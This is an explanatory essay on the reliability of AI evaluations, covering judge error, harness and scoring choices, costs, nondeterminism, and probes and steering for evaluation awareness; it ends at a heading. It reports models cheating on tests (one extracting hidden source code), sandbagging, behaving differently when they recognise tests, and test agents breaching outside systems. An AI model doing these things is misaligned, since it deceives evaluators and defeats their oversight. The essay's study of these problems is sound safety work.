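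A comparison of two models can mislead if the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose both models cheat in 3% of runs and the judge catches 90% of the cheating, but it wrongly flags 1% of one model's honest runs and 3% of the other's, perhaps because the second writes longer explanations. The measured rates are then 3.7% and 5.6%. With 2,000 independent runs of each model, that difference is statistically significant, and anyone who reruns the test with the same judge will probably find it again, even though it comes entirely from the judge's errors.

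Social scientists face the same problem when they use language models to label texts, for example by party ideology, and then test hypotheses on the labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and several prompts. They collected 13 million labels, tested 2,361 hypotheses and compared each conclusion with the one from human labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and the small models for about half. Missing a real effect was more common than finding a false one.

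Those figures assume a researcher who picks a reasonable setup without seeking a particular result. Someone who wants a particular result can get it much more often by trying different models and prompts. Where the human labels showed no significant effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one in 94.4% of cases. Where the labels did show an effect, at least one combination reversed its direction in 68.3% of cases.

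Baumann and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth and count a conclusion as changed when it crosses the 5% threshold. A few labels can push a result near the threshold across it, and the error rate for such results approaches 70%. So the 31% partly reflects how fragile significance tests are. Prompt wording also mattered less than the headline suggests. The choice of prompt contributed less than 1% of the explained variation in errors, compared with 21% for the task. This is consistent with the 94.4%, because a search over many models and prompts succeeds if even one combination gives a wrong result.

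People can check the judge. If they grade a sample of the same runs, the evaluator can estimate s and f and recover the true rate:

p = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

In the example, (3.7 − 1) / (90 − 1) recovers the 3% rate of cheating. But the sample that people check has to be large. If they check 100 honest runs and find no false alarms, the false-alarm rate f could still be 3%, as high as the rate of cheating. For rare behaviour, it is more efficient to have people read every transcript the judge flags, about 73 of the 2,000 here, and then check a sample of the rest for missed cases.

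### The harness

Changes to the harness have moved recent scores further than most changes of wording. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, which a model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's scores under two harnesses, published on the same day:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
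|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra has to select what to write down and carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense the history when it grows long.

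The effect of reasoning effort also depended on the harness. Changing the effort setting moved the score by up to 45 points under the Standard harness and by 3 under the adapter. An evaluator who had tested effort only under the adapter would have concluded that it hardly matters. Evaluators need to test combinations of settings, because changing one at a time can miss such interactions.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the official harness lowered the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. With both problems fixed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

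Comparing scores from different harnesses can be meaningless. OpenAI's launch announcement gave Astra's score as 99.9%, and many outlets compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the news site TNW, acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

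### What counts as success

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, obtained three very different results from a single set of runs. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

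| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure probably underestimates what Sol could do by honest means, since it might have solved some of those tasks properly. Counting them all as successes overestimates it, and discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

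More runs of the same test would narrow the intervals but wouldn't make the three estimates agree. Changing the test might bring them closer. METR believes that the prompts and task wording influence how often a model cheats, so an evaluator could state the rules more plainly and test again.

A scoring rule can mislead even when models don't cheat. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix faults in real software and pass if their fixes satisfy automatic checks. METR found in March 2026 that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that passed.

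### How the curve is fitted

The analysis adds choices of its own. METR assumes that a model with time horizon h completes a task of length t with probability

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until March 2026 the calculation also penalised large values of β, which made every curve too shallow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that removing this mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

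A shallow curve exaggerates a strong model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This happens because few test tasks are that long, so the curve has to extend beyond most of the data. If a model completes 80% of tasks lasting 1.2 hours, the formula puts its horizon at 12 hours with a slope of β = 0.6 and at 6.8 hours with β = 0.8.

After the correction, METR fitted about a dozen reasonable curves to the results of Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours. The horizon estimates differed by a factor of about 1.5. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success perversely lowered the horizon to 9 hours, because a few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve.

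The choice of tasks mattered more. Leaving out the tasks whose details are public, about 15% of the total, cut Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of them. Most of the alternative curves fell inside METR's usual confidence interval, which already allows for the choice of tasks and often extends by a factor of 2 in each direction.

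Evaluators also choose a budget. In a separate note on metrics, METR points out that a score at a fixed budget is a good summary only if spending more would hardly raise it. Otherwise, readers need to know how the score rises with spending, because two evaluators with different budgets will report different abilities for the same model.

### Running every reasonable specification

Cheap reruns also provide a remedy, because an evaluator can report results for every reasonable specification instead of only the best one. In the cheating example, the evaluator would list the 120 specifications before looking at any results, run them all and publish the whole distribution. To use invented figures, the median rate might be 3%, with nine in ten specifications giving between 1.5% and 6%, and extremes of 1% and 8%. Readers could then see how much the rate depends on the specification, which they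 couldn't learn from the 3% alone. They could also see which choice matters most. If the rate differs by 3 points between the two judges but by only half a point across the five prompts, the evaluator should check the judges before rewriting the prompts.

Some of the variation in scores across specifications is due to chance. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and each has an independent standard error of 1.2 points, the standard deviation without that chance variation is about √(2² − 1.2²) = 1.6 points.

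A comparison between two models may vary less across specifications than either model's cheating rate. Suppose the new model cheats less than the old one under 112 of 120 specifications. This is good evidence that the finding doesn't depend on a single choice, but the 112 results aren't independent, because the specifications share tasks and often transcripts. To test whether chance could explain the result, the evaluator can swap the two models' results on randomly chosen tasks, making the same swaps under every specification, and recount. If the evaluator repeats this many times and the new model cheats less under 112 or more specifications in fewer than 5% of the repeats, chance is an unlikely explanation.

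When there are too many specifications to test fully, an algorithm can search for those that give the highest and lowest scores. Sclar and colleagues' program tries each format on a few questions, then tests the formats that look best on more questions. It then does the same for those that look worst. It covered the 320 formats for GPT-3.5 at an average cost of under $10 per task.

Few researchers report even ordinary statistical uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. ARC Prize now plans to publish clearly labelled scores from both of its harnesses. METR's dozen curves are a good example of reporting results from several analyses in the same way.

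### Which specification resembles real use

A full set of specifications shows how much the result depends on the evaluator's choices, but not which choice is right. An error that all the specifications share will not appear in the spread of results. For example, the spread would not have revealed the problem with METR's penalty on steep curves if every alternative had kept that penalty. The middle of the range isn't necessarily closest to the truth either, because the evaluator decided which specifications to include. Adding ten more harnesses that discard the model's reasoning would lower Astra's median score on ARC-AGI-3, even though Astra itself would be unchanged.

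OpenAI recommends testing with the settings it uses in its own products, since these best match real use. Those settings also give its models higher scores, but the advice is sound for a developer deciding whether to release a product. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same conditions, and because ARC Prize believes a truly general AI should be able to manage its own notes. The two harnesses measure performance under different conditions, so a reader has to know which conditions matter for a given decision. A customer who connects the model to poor software may get results closer to the lower score, while an attacker who builds better software than OpenAI's may get more out of the model than either test did.

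If an evaluator knew how often each kind of use occurs, they could weight the specifications by those frequencies. If a model cheats 1% of the time under one harness and 8% under another, its overall rate is 1.7% when 90% of real work resembles the first harness and 10% resembles the second, and 7.3% when those shares are reversed. The evaluator has to get the shares from records of how people use the model.

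## Whether tests are still cheap and exactly repeatable

Running every reasonable specification is practical only if runs are cheap, and tracing a changed score to one specification requires that nothing else changed between runs. Both conditions held fairly well when most tests consisted of short questions. They hold less well for tests of agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line.

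### What a test costs

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks of programming, web use, scientific work and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each, not far from the dollar a run assumed earlier for the cheating test. But *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found from the same leaderboard's records that one attempt at repairing a software fault cost anywhere from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and harness, with a median of $3.26. The 2,000 runs of the cheating test would cost about $6,500 at that median. At $32 a run they would cost $64,000, more than the median pivotal drug trial spends on one patient.

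Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives the AI costs in this table. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other people to use.)

| Test | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | One agent, 50 customer-service tasks | $0.31 to $180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent, 50 software faults | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent, 165 questions that need web research | $7.80 to $2,829 |
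| MLE-bench | One agent, 75 machine-learning contests | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent, replicating 20 research papers | about $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models, nine benchmarks, one run per task | about $40,000 |
| The same with eight runs per task | | about $320,000 |
| Median pivotal drug trial | 495 patients | $19 million |

AI tests remain far cheaper than trials. Even the $320,000 is less than the median trial spends on nine patients. But a trialist runs a pivotal trial once or twice, while a team developing an agent may test it again after every change, and fifty rounds of PaperBench would cost $475,000.

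Hugging Face's estimate allows for eight runs because an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time. On one customer-service benchmark, success can fall from 60% in a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed in all eight. If the agent had a 60% chance of success on every task and its runs were independent, it would succeed in all eight on only 0.6⁸ ≈ 1.7% of tasks. It must therefore be reliable on some tasks and poor at others, and a single run cannot show which tasks it does reliably.

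Eight runs are harder to justify for an average score. In the earlier example of a 200-item test, running each item eight times instead of twice costs four times as much but narrows the margin of error only from 5.7 points to 4.5.

Adding new test items can cost more than running a test again. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, describes a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. The new version would need serious, unpublished software flaws, each of which can sell for $50,000 to $100,000. At those prices, one item would cost more than all 21,730 runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

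### Shorter tests

Question-and-answer tests were once expensive too. In 2022, running one model through HELM, a large collection of such tests from Stanford, cost up to $10,926. Perlitz and colleagues then found they could cut HELM's computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still get nearly the same ranking of models. Another team cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 and could still estimate a model's score with an error of about 2%.

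This works because most questions do little to separate one model from another. A question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, says nothing about which model is better. In a standard model of test results, the information a question provides about ability is proportional to

p(1 − p)

where p is the chance of a right answer. This is 0.25 when p is one-half, 0.21 when p is 0.3, and only 0.05 when p is 0.05.

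Ndzomga applied the same idea to agents by keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier attempts had passed. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which makes a test 1.8 to 3.3 times smaller (Hugging Face gives the range as 2 to 3.5 times). Agent benchmarks start with far fewer tasks, so there is less to remove, and a benchmark of 50 tasks can't be cut a hundredfold. Results also depend on the harness, so the chosen tasks have to work for future harnesses too.

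The shortened tests still ranked agents well. Across Ndzomga's checks, the best methods of choosing tasks gave a rank correlation of 0.90 to 0.96 with the full benchmarks, and even with an unfamiliar harness about nine in ten pairs of agents came out in the right order. The shortened tests predicted the actual scores much less accurately, explaining 90% of the variation in scores in the easiest check but only 65% with an unfamiliar harness and 54% in another check.

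A shortened test is therefore good enough for choosing between two agents, but not for deciding whether a 3% rate of cheating is acceptable. The filter would greatly overstate the rate of a rare behaviour, because most tasks would fall outside the 30–70% band and the few left would be those most likely to elicit it. Ndzomga had a mild version of this problem with SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, and left it out of the main results because only four of its tasks fell inside the band.

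### Early stopping and falling prices

Another way to save money is to stop a run once its result is clear. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that took 45 steps to repair a software fault. It made its only change to the code at step 23 and spent the rest of the run checking that change. They trained two small programs on records of past runs, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. Either can end a run once its prediction reaches a high enough level of confidence.

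On SWE-bench Verified, this method stopped about 35% of runs early and predicted their results with 95% accuracy. It saved 26% of the steps and shifted each agent's score by 1.1 points on average. On two other benchmarks, it saved 13% to 25% of the steps. If these savings multiplied with Ndzomga's, the $320,000 set of tests would cost roughly $70,000 to $160,000.

Early stopping suits tests of whether a model can do a task, but it would ruin the cheating test. An evaluator who stops a run once the program works, or clearly won't, can't see whether the model would have gone on to rewrite the program's test or what it would have claimed in its final report.

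Prices are also falling. In the leaderboard's records, at September 2025 prices, Claude Opus 4.1 cost up to $32 per software fault. Shi and colleagues cite a different leaderboard from June 2026, on which three leading models cost $1.43 to $1.87 per task on the full version of the same benchmark. The comparison is rough because the harnesses differ, but that difference alone probably doesn't explain so large a gap. Some of the expense was avoidable. On a set of web tasks, one combination of model and harness scored 40% for $1,577, while another scored 42% for $171.

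Tests do not necessarily get cheaper when token prices fall, because evaluators move to longer tasks once models can solve the short ones. On the June 2026 leaderboard, one run of a benchmark of software faults that involve images still cost up to $2,270. Some testers told Axios that good tests of models' security skills are becoming too expensive to build because bigger tests use more and more computing.

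### Who can afford to repeat a test

These sums matter little to a developer that has spent $50 million to $100 million training a model, but they matter to university researchers, government institutes and journalists. Running PaperBench three times on each of six models, about the least a researcher would want for a published comparison, would cost more than $150,000. OpenAI released a cheaper version of PaperBench because many groups could not afford the full one.

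Cheap reruns expose chance findings only if someone pays for them, and the people with the most reason to doubt a developer's result often have the least money to check it. Drug companies pay for their own trials too, but the FDA then reviews the results.

Sharing logs would reduce the cost of testing. Kapoor and colleagues published the logs of all their runs, about 2.5 billion tokens, so anyone can apply a different LLM judge or counting rule without paying for new runs. In the earlier example, existing logs would be enough for 90 of the 120 specifications. The other 30 would still need new runs, because logs can't show how a model would have responded to a different prompt. The logs also helped Kapoor and colleagues catch their own mistake. Test data had leaked into one harness, and they had to discard its results after paying for them.

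### Why temperature zero does not give identical answers

A model at a temperature of zero often gives different answers to the same prompt, even though it always picks the most likely word. The differences start with rounding in the model's calculations.

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

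A model computes a number z for each possible next word by doing a huge number of such sums. A company's server processes many people's requests together in a batch to use its chips efficiently. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chips, divide up the sums differently depending on the batch's size. So the number of other people using the service at that moment can change the order of addition, which shifts z slightly.

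The shift is usually too small to matter. But when two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and that changes the context for everything the model writes afterward.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, demonstrates this with a Qwen model of 235 billion weights. The researchers asked it 1,000 times, at a temperature of zero, to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and later near-ties between possible next tokens split them further. When the researchers replaced the kernels with ones that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

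An older explanation for varying answers is that the many parts of a chip work at once and may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is wrong for language models, because the same calculation on the same batch gives exactly the same result every time. But in *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026), a standard kernel on Nvidia's H100 chip gave varying answers even when the model received one request at a time, with nothing else in the batch. In one case, a word's score z fell from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, which let another word overtake it. Switching off that kernel removed the variation.

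### The price of exact repetition

Kernels that always add in the same order are slower, and published figures for the slowdown seem to conflict. Thinking Machines Lab's server took 26 seconds to process 1,000 short requests with the usual kernels, 55 seconds with the first version of its fixed-order kernels and 42 seconds after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) cites a slowdown of 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab and claims one of 34.35% for SGLang, LMSYS's software for running models. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a server produces 56% less text per second if even one request in the batch must be exactly repeatable.

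The figures look more alike once they are all in the same unit:

| Measurement | Published figure | Time for the same work (usual kernels = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, first version | 55 seconds against 26 | 2.1 |
| Thinking Machines Lab, improved | 42 seconds against 26 | 1.6 |
| LMSYS, average of six tests | 34.35% more time | 1.3 |
| *LLM-42*, one request that needs it | 56% less text per second | 2.3 |

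The 61.5% figure is the slowdown from 26 seconds to the improved version's 42. The remaining differences could plausibly come from different models, chips and workloads. An evaluator could accept any of these slowdowns, since even the largest little more than doubles the running time.

Newer methods are faster. *CoRun* (2026) claims 15% to 324% more output per second than kernels that work the same way at every batch size. Qi and colleagues keep the ordinary kernels but fix the size and layout of the batch, so the sums for a protected request always happen in the same order. They report that this takes less than 1% longer than ordinary batching in the same software. Both figures come from the methods' inventors, so they may be optimistic.

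But switching on an exact mode doesn't guarantee exact results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the exact modes of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used program. With a Llama model, vLLM's mode reproduced every z exactly in every comparison. But with a small Gemma model, all four exact configurations tested produced every kind of mismatch the paper checked for. In one configuration, only 193 of 296 comparisons matched when the batch changed.

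That standard is much stricter than most evaluators need, because z can differ in its last digit without changing a single word. When Qi and colleagues changed the batch for 188 requests that required the model to operate software, the model's command changed in two of them.

### Rounding and test scores

A change in 1% of answers would hardly move an average, but models that reason at length pass through many more near-ties between possible next words, so rounding has more chances to change their answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested four small models at a temperature of zero under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 combinations was 9.15 points on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 1.04 points on MATH500, a larger set. These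 runs used the usual 16-bit numbers. With 32-bit numbers, which round much more finely, the standard deviations fell to zero and 0.12 points.

Nine points sounds alarming, but AIME'24 has only 30 problems. If a model had an even chance of solving each one, luck alone would give a standard deviation of

√(0.25 / 30) ≈ 9.1 points

So changing the hardware altered the results about as much as a fresh random run would. A single run at a temperature of zero is therefore as uncertain as a single random run, though the evaluator reporting it may not realise this. Yuan and colleagues recommend that evaluators either do several runs at a higher temperature and report a margin of error, or use 32-bit arithmetic if they rely on a single run at zero.

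Evaluators don't need exact repetition to estimate a rate, but they do need it to investigate a single event. Suppose the model hides a doctored test in only one run out of 1,000. If the evaluator can reproduce that run exactly, they can change one sentence of the prompt and see whether the deception disappears, without waiting for another 1,000 runs to produce a second case. SGLang lets users set a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, so exact reproduction can also work at temperatures above zero.

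### Models and surroundings that change

A seed fixes only the random draws. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that it cannot keep a web page or a database from changing or a connection from timing out. An agent that searches the web on Tuesday may find a page that was not there on Monday. The evaluator can record what each tool returned and play it back, but the recording no longer helps once the agent tries something it did not try the first time.

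The model itself may change too. Most outside evaluators have no copy of the leading models and send requests to the company's servers instead. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the weights behind the same address without telling anyone. Services that resell access to many models may also supply versions with more coarsely rounded weights under the same name. An evaluator who gets a different score a month later can't tell whether the cause is chance, a change to the model or a change to the software that serves it. Updates can also break harnesses. Several stopped working with two of OpenAI's models when the company withdrew a setting they used.

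Olah's remark that he can record from the same neurons again holds for anyone who has kept the weights, and anyone can keep the weights of a model released for download. When a company retires a hosted model whose weights it never released, outsiders can no longer repeat any test of it. The developer can repeat an old test exactly only if it has kept the weights, the old harness and the serving software.

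### Tests that reached outsiders

Evaluators could repeat earlier tests freely partly because a failed run hurt nobody. That changed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test. A wave of similar admissions followed, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Models from at least one other developer had also reached real organisations' systems during evaluations. By the end of September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some testing. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, but no court has yet ruled on that claim.

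A drug trial can injure people, but they have agreed to take part and doctors watch them for side effects. The organisations that the models reached had not agreed to take part, so evaluators of capable agents have to consider whether a run is worth the risk. Olah, comparing his work with experiments on animals, was glad not to face that question.

Tighter isolation reduces the danger but makes a test less like real use, since much of what agents do for customers requires access to outside systems. Isolation may also fail. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builder. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests, so outsiders should begin testing before a model is ready for release.

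### Days instead of weeks

Outside testers often run out of time before money. Some told Axios that developers now give them days with a new model instead of weeks. Testers often share one connection, and the developer limits the number of requests. Kapoor and colleagues cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by using hundreds of machines at once, but extra machines do not help a tester whose connection is the bottleneck.

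If the connection allows 50 runs an hour, the 2,000 runs of the cheating test would take 40 hours, which is manageable. The 60,000 runs needed to cover all 120 specifications would take 50 days. A developer with its own servers could do the same work much faster.

Chan traces these problems to developers giving access voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on good terms with them. Testers therefore have a reason not to complain about short deadlines, and perhaps to word unfavourable results carefully.

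OpenAI has since promised outside testers more access. In September 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had named no partners and set no terms of access for this plan. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro, they may receive model versions saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each assessment needs. Goodfire will analyse models while OpenAI trains them, and METR will examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

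OpenAI's programme is a real improvement on a few days with a finished model, but it falls short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, which was that independent evaluators would have access like that of employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but also says that the programme does not meet that commitment. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that each assessor's access is very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the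 arrangements over time. Testers outside the four organisations still depend on the time and access a developer chooses to give them before a release.

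## What evaluators learn by looking inside a model

Good behaviour can have more than one cause, and an outside tester with more time would only see more of the behaviour. Suppose the model in the cheating example reported every planted error. It may be honest, or it may have noticed that 200 programming tasks with broken tests look like an experiment. Its answers would be the same either way, but an evaluator with white-box access can look for the difference in its activations.

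Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not the model mentions it. This awareness weakens evaluators' claim to exact control. They can still isolate the effect of one sentence in the prompt by comparing two copies of a model, but both copies may be behaving as they do only in tests. Clinical trialists have a milder version of this problem, since patients who know they are in a trial may take better care of themselves, but the drug can't detect the trial and act differently.

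Models' awareness of being tested already affects what developers publish. Anthropic used to report how its models behaved in invented scenarios that tempted them to commit blackmail or murder, or to frame someone for a crime. It withheld the full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said that it recognised the scenarios as tests, according to a passage that Willison quotes from the model's system card (the report a developer publishes about its tests of a new model). Anthropic also assumed that the model recognised the scenarios when it didn't say so. Anthropic later found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the two versions of Anthropic's November 2026 model, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, said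 they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude.

### Reading a property with a linear probe

At each word, every layer of a language model (one stage of its calculation) produces a list of thousands of numbers, the activations. A linear probe is a direction in the space of those numbers along which some property increases. To find a direction for evaluation awareness, an evaluator records the activations h at one layer while the model processes text about being tested, does the same for text about ordinary use, and subtracts the averages:

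d = average h (testing) − average h (ordinary use)

The evaluator scales d to a length of 1 and scores a new text by h · d, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. If each activation had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) in testing and (1, 1) in ordinary use, d would be (1, 0). A new activation of (2.6, 4) would score 2.6, and the 4 would have no effect because the second number's average is the same for both kinds of text.

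Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built such probes for Llama-3.3-70B. They made the one that worked best across datasets by asking the model whether it was aware of being evaluated and comparing its activations at the answer "yes" with those at "no". On a separate set of texts from testing and real use, this probe scored a randomly chosen test text higher than a randomly chosen real-use text 82% of the time. The figure was 52% for a random direction, 58% for prompt length and 60% for the number of special characters.

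They also applied the probe to four sets of prompts that researchers use to study deception. It classified all the prompts in a set about insider trading as tests, along with 94% of those in a set about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), 81% of those in a role-playing set, and 37% of those in a set of short, fairly realistic situations. If the probe is accurate, Llama represented most of these prompts as artificial.

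The probe may track surface features. Texts that it classified as tests often had more formatting, and it wrongly flagged real users' questions that looked like mathematics benchmarks. Length and special characters can't explain its success on their own, but a probe could combine dozens of such clues. A stricter check would present the same question as a test and as ordinary work, with the same layout both times. The mathematics questions are ambiguous evidence, though, because the probe is supposed to measure the model's impression, and a model may well mistake a student's homework for a benchmark.

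Even an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain some information. A model may represent that a text is in French, or that it looks like a test, without that information affecting a particular choice. To learn whether it does, the evaluator has to change the activations and see whether the choice changes.

### Changing a property by steering

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

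h′ = h + αd

A positive α strengthens the property and a negative α weakens it. The model then continues its calculation from the altered numbers.

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tested whether steering can undo evaluation awareness. The researchers first trained a model on documents stating that it adds type hints (optional labels in Python programs) during evaluation but not in real use, and that a certain cue always means it is being tested. They then trained it to write the hints in evaluations. After this training, the model used type hints more often in tests than in ordinary work. When the researchers steered it away from evaluation awareness, it wrote code as it did in ordinary work, even with the cue present.

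They built the direction from the original model, before any of this training, so an evaluator could use the same method without examples of the behaviour that the model hides in tests. The result is encouraging, but type hints are harmless, and the training documents explicitly described how the model behaves in evaluations. A tendency that arose by accident might be less closely tied to the model's awareness of being tested.

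Steering worked much less well for Nguyen and colleagues. They asked Llama 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and it got 58.6% right. When they told it to underperform, it got 15.6%. They then tried to recover the lost 43 points by steering with their probes and with features from a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations down into many separate components. Researchers label these components by the kinds of text that activate them.

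| Attempt | Share of lost accuracy recovered | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with the probes | under 5% | under 18% |
| Best sparse-autoencoder feature | 25% | 26% |
| A feature for Japanese emoticons | 22% | 25% |
| A sentence in the prompt about being deployed | 83% | 51% |

Steering results can mislead. The emoticon feature has no apparent connection with sandbagging, yet steering with it worked almost as well as steering with the best feature. Perhaps pushing the model hard in any of many directions disrupts whatever it is doing, including following an instruction to fail. An evaluator who had tried only features related to deception would have credited them with the recovery. Nguyen and colleagues say they can't tell whether steering changed the model's beliefs or merely added well-aimed noise.

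The best method in the table needed no white-box access. But the model was underperforming because it had been prompted to, so it isn't surprising that another prompt could reverse this. A model that hides an ability without being prompted to might ignore the extra sentence or treat it as further evidence that it is being tested.

### Describing activations in words

A probe answers only the question its builder thought to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that doesn't need a question. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers train both copies to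 make the rebuilt version as close as possible to the original, which they measure as

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (variance of the original activations)

The score is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This measure doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In early attempts, some became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore start by training both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, prompted to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. This brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4 before the main training starts, but the descriptions also inherit some of Opus 4.5's guesses about how models think. To check whether the two copies were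 using a private code, the researchers shuffled the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions still contain many false statements. One description for a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Broad themes were right more often than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could establish these patterns only for claims about the text, which anyone can check, because they had no such check for claims about what the model believes.

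They therefore treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses. In one test of Claude Opus 4.6, they rigged a calculator tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own answer. A separate method, which traces how parts of the model influence one another, supported this. In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, as if the model took the writer for a Russian speaker. That led the team to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, a cause they probably would not have found by reading the model's replies alone.

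This kind of inspection takes a lot of computation. The main training for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so the verbalizer would have to write about 5 million tokens to describe every token of a 10,000-token transcript. Evaluators therefore sample only a few tokens and may miss the important one.

### Unstated awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

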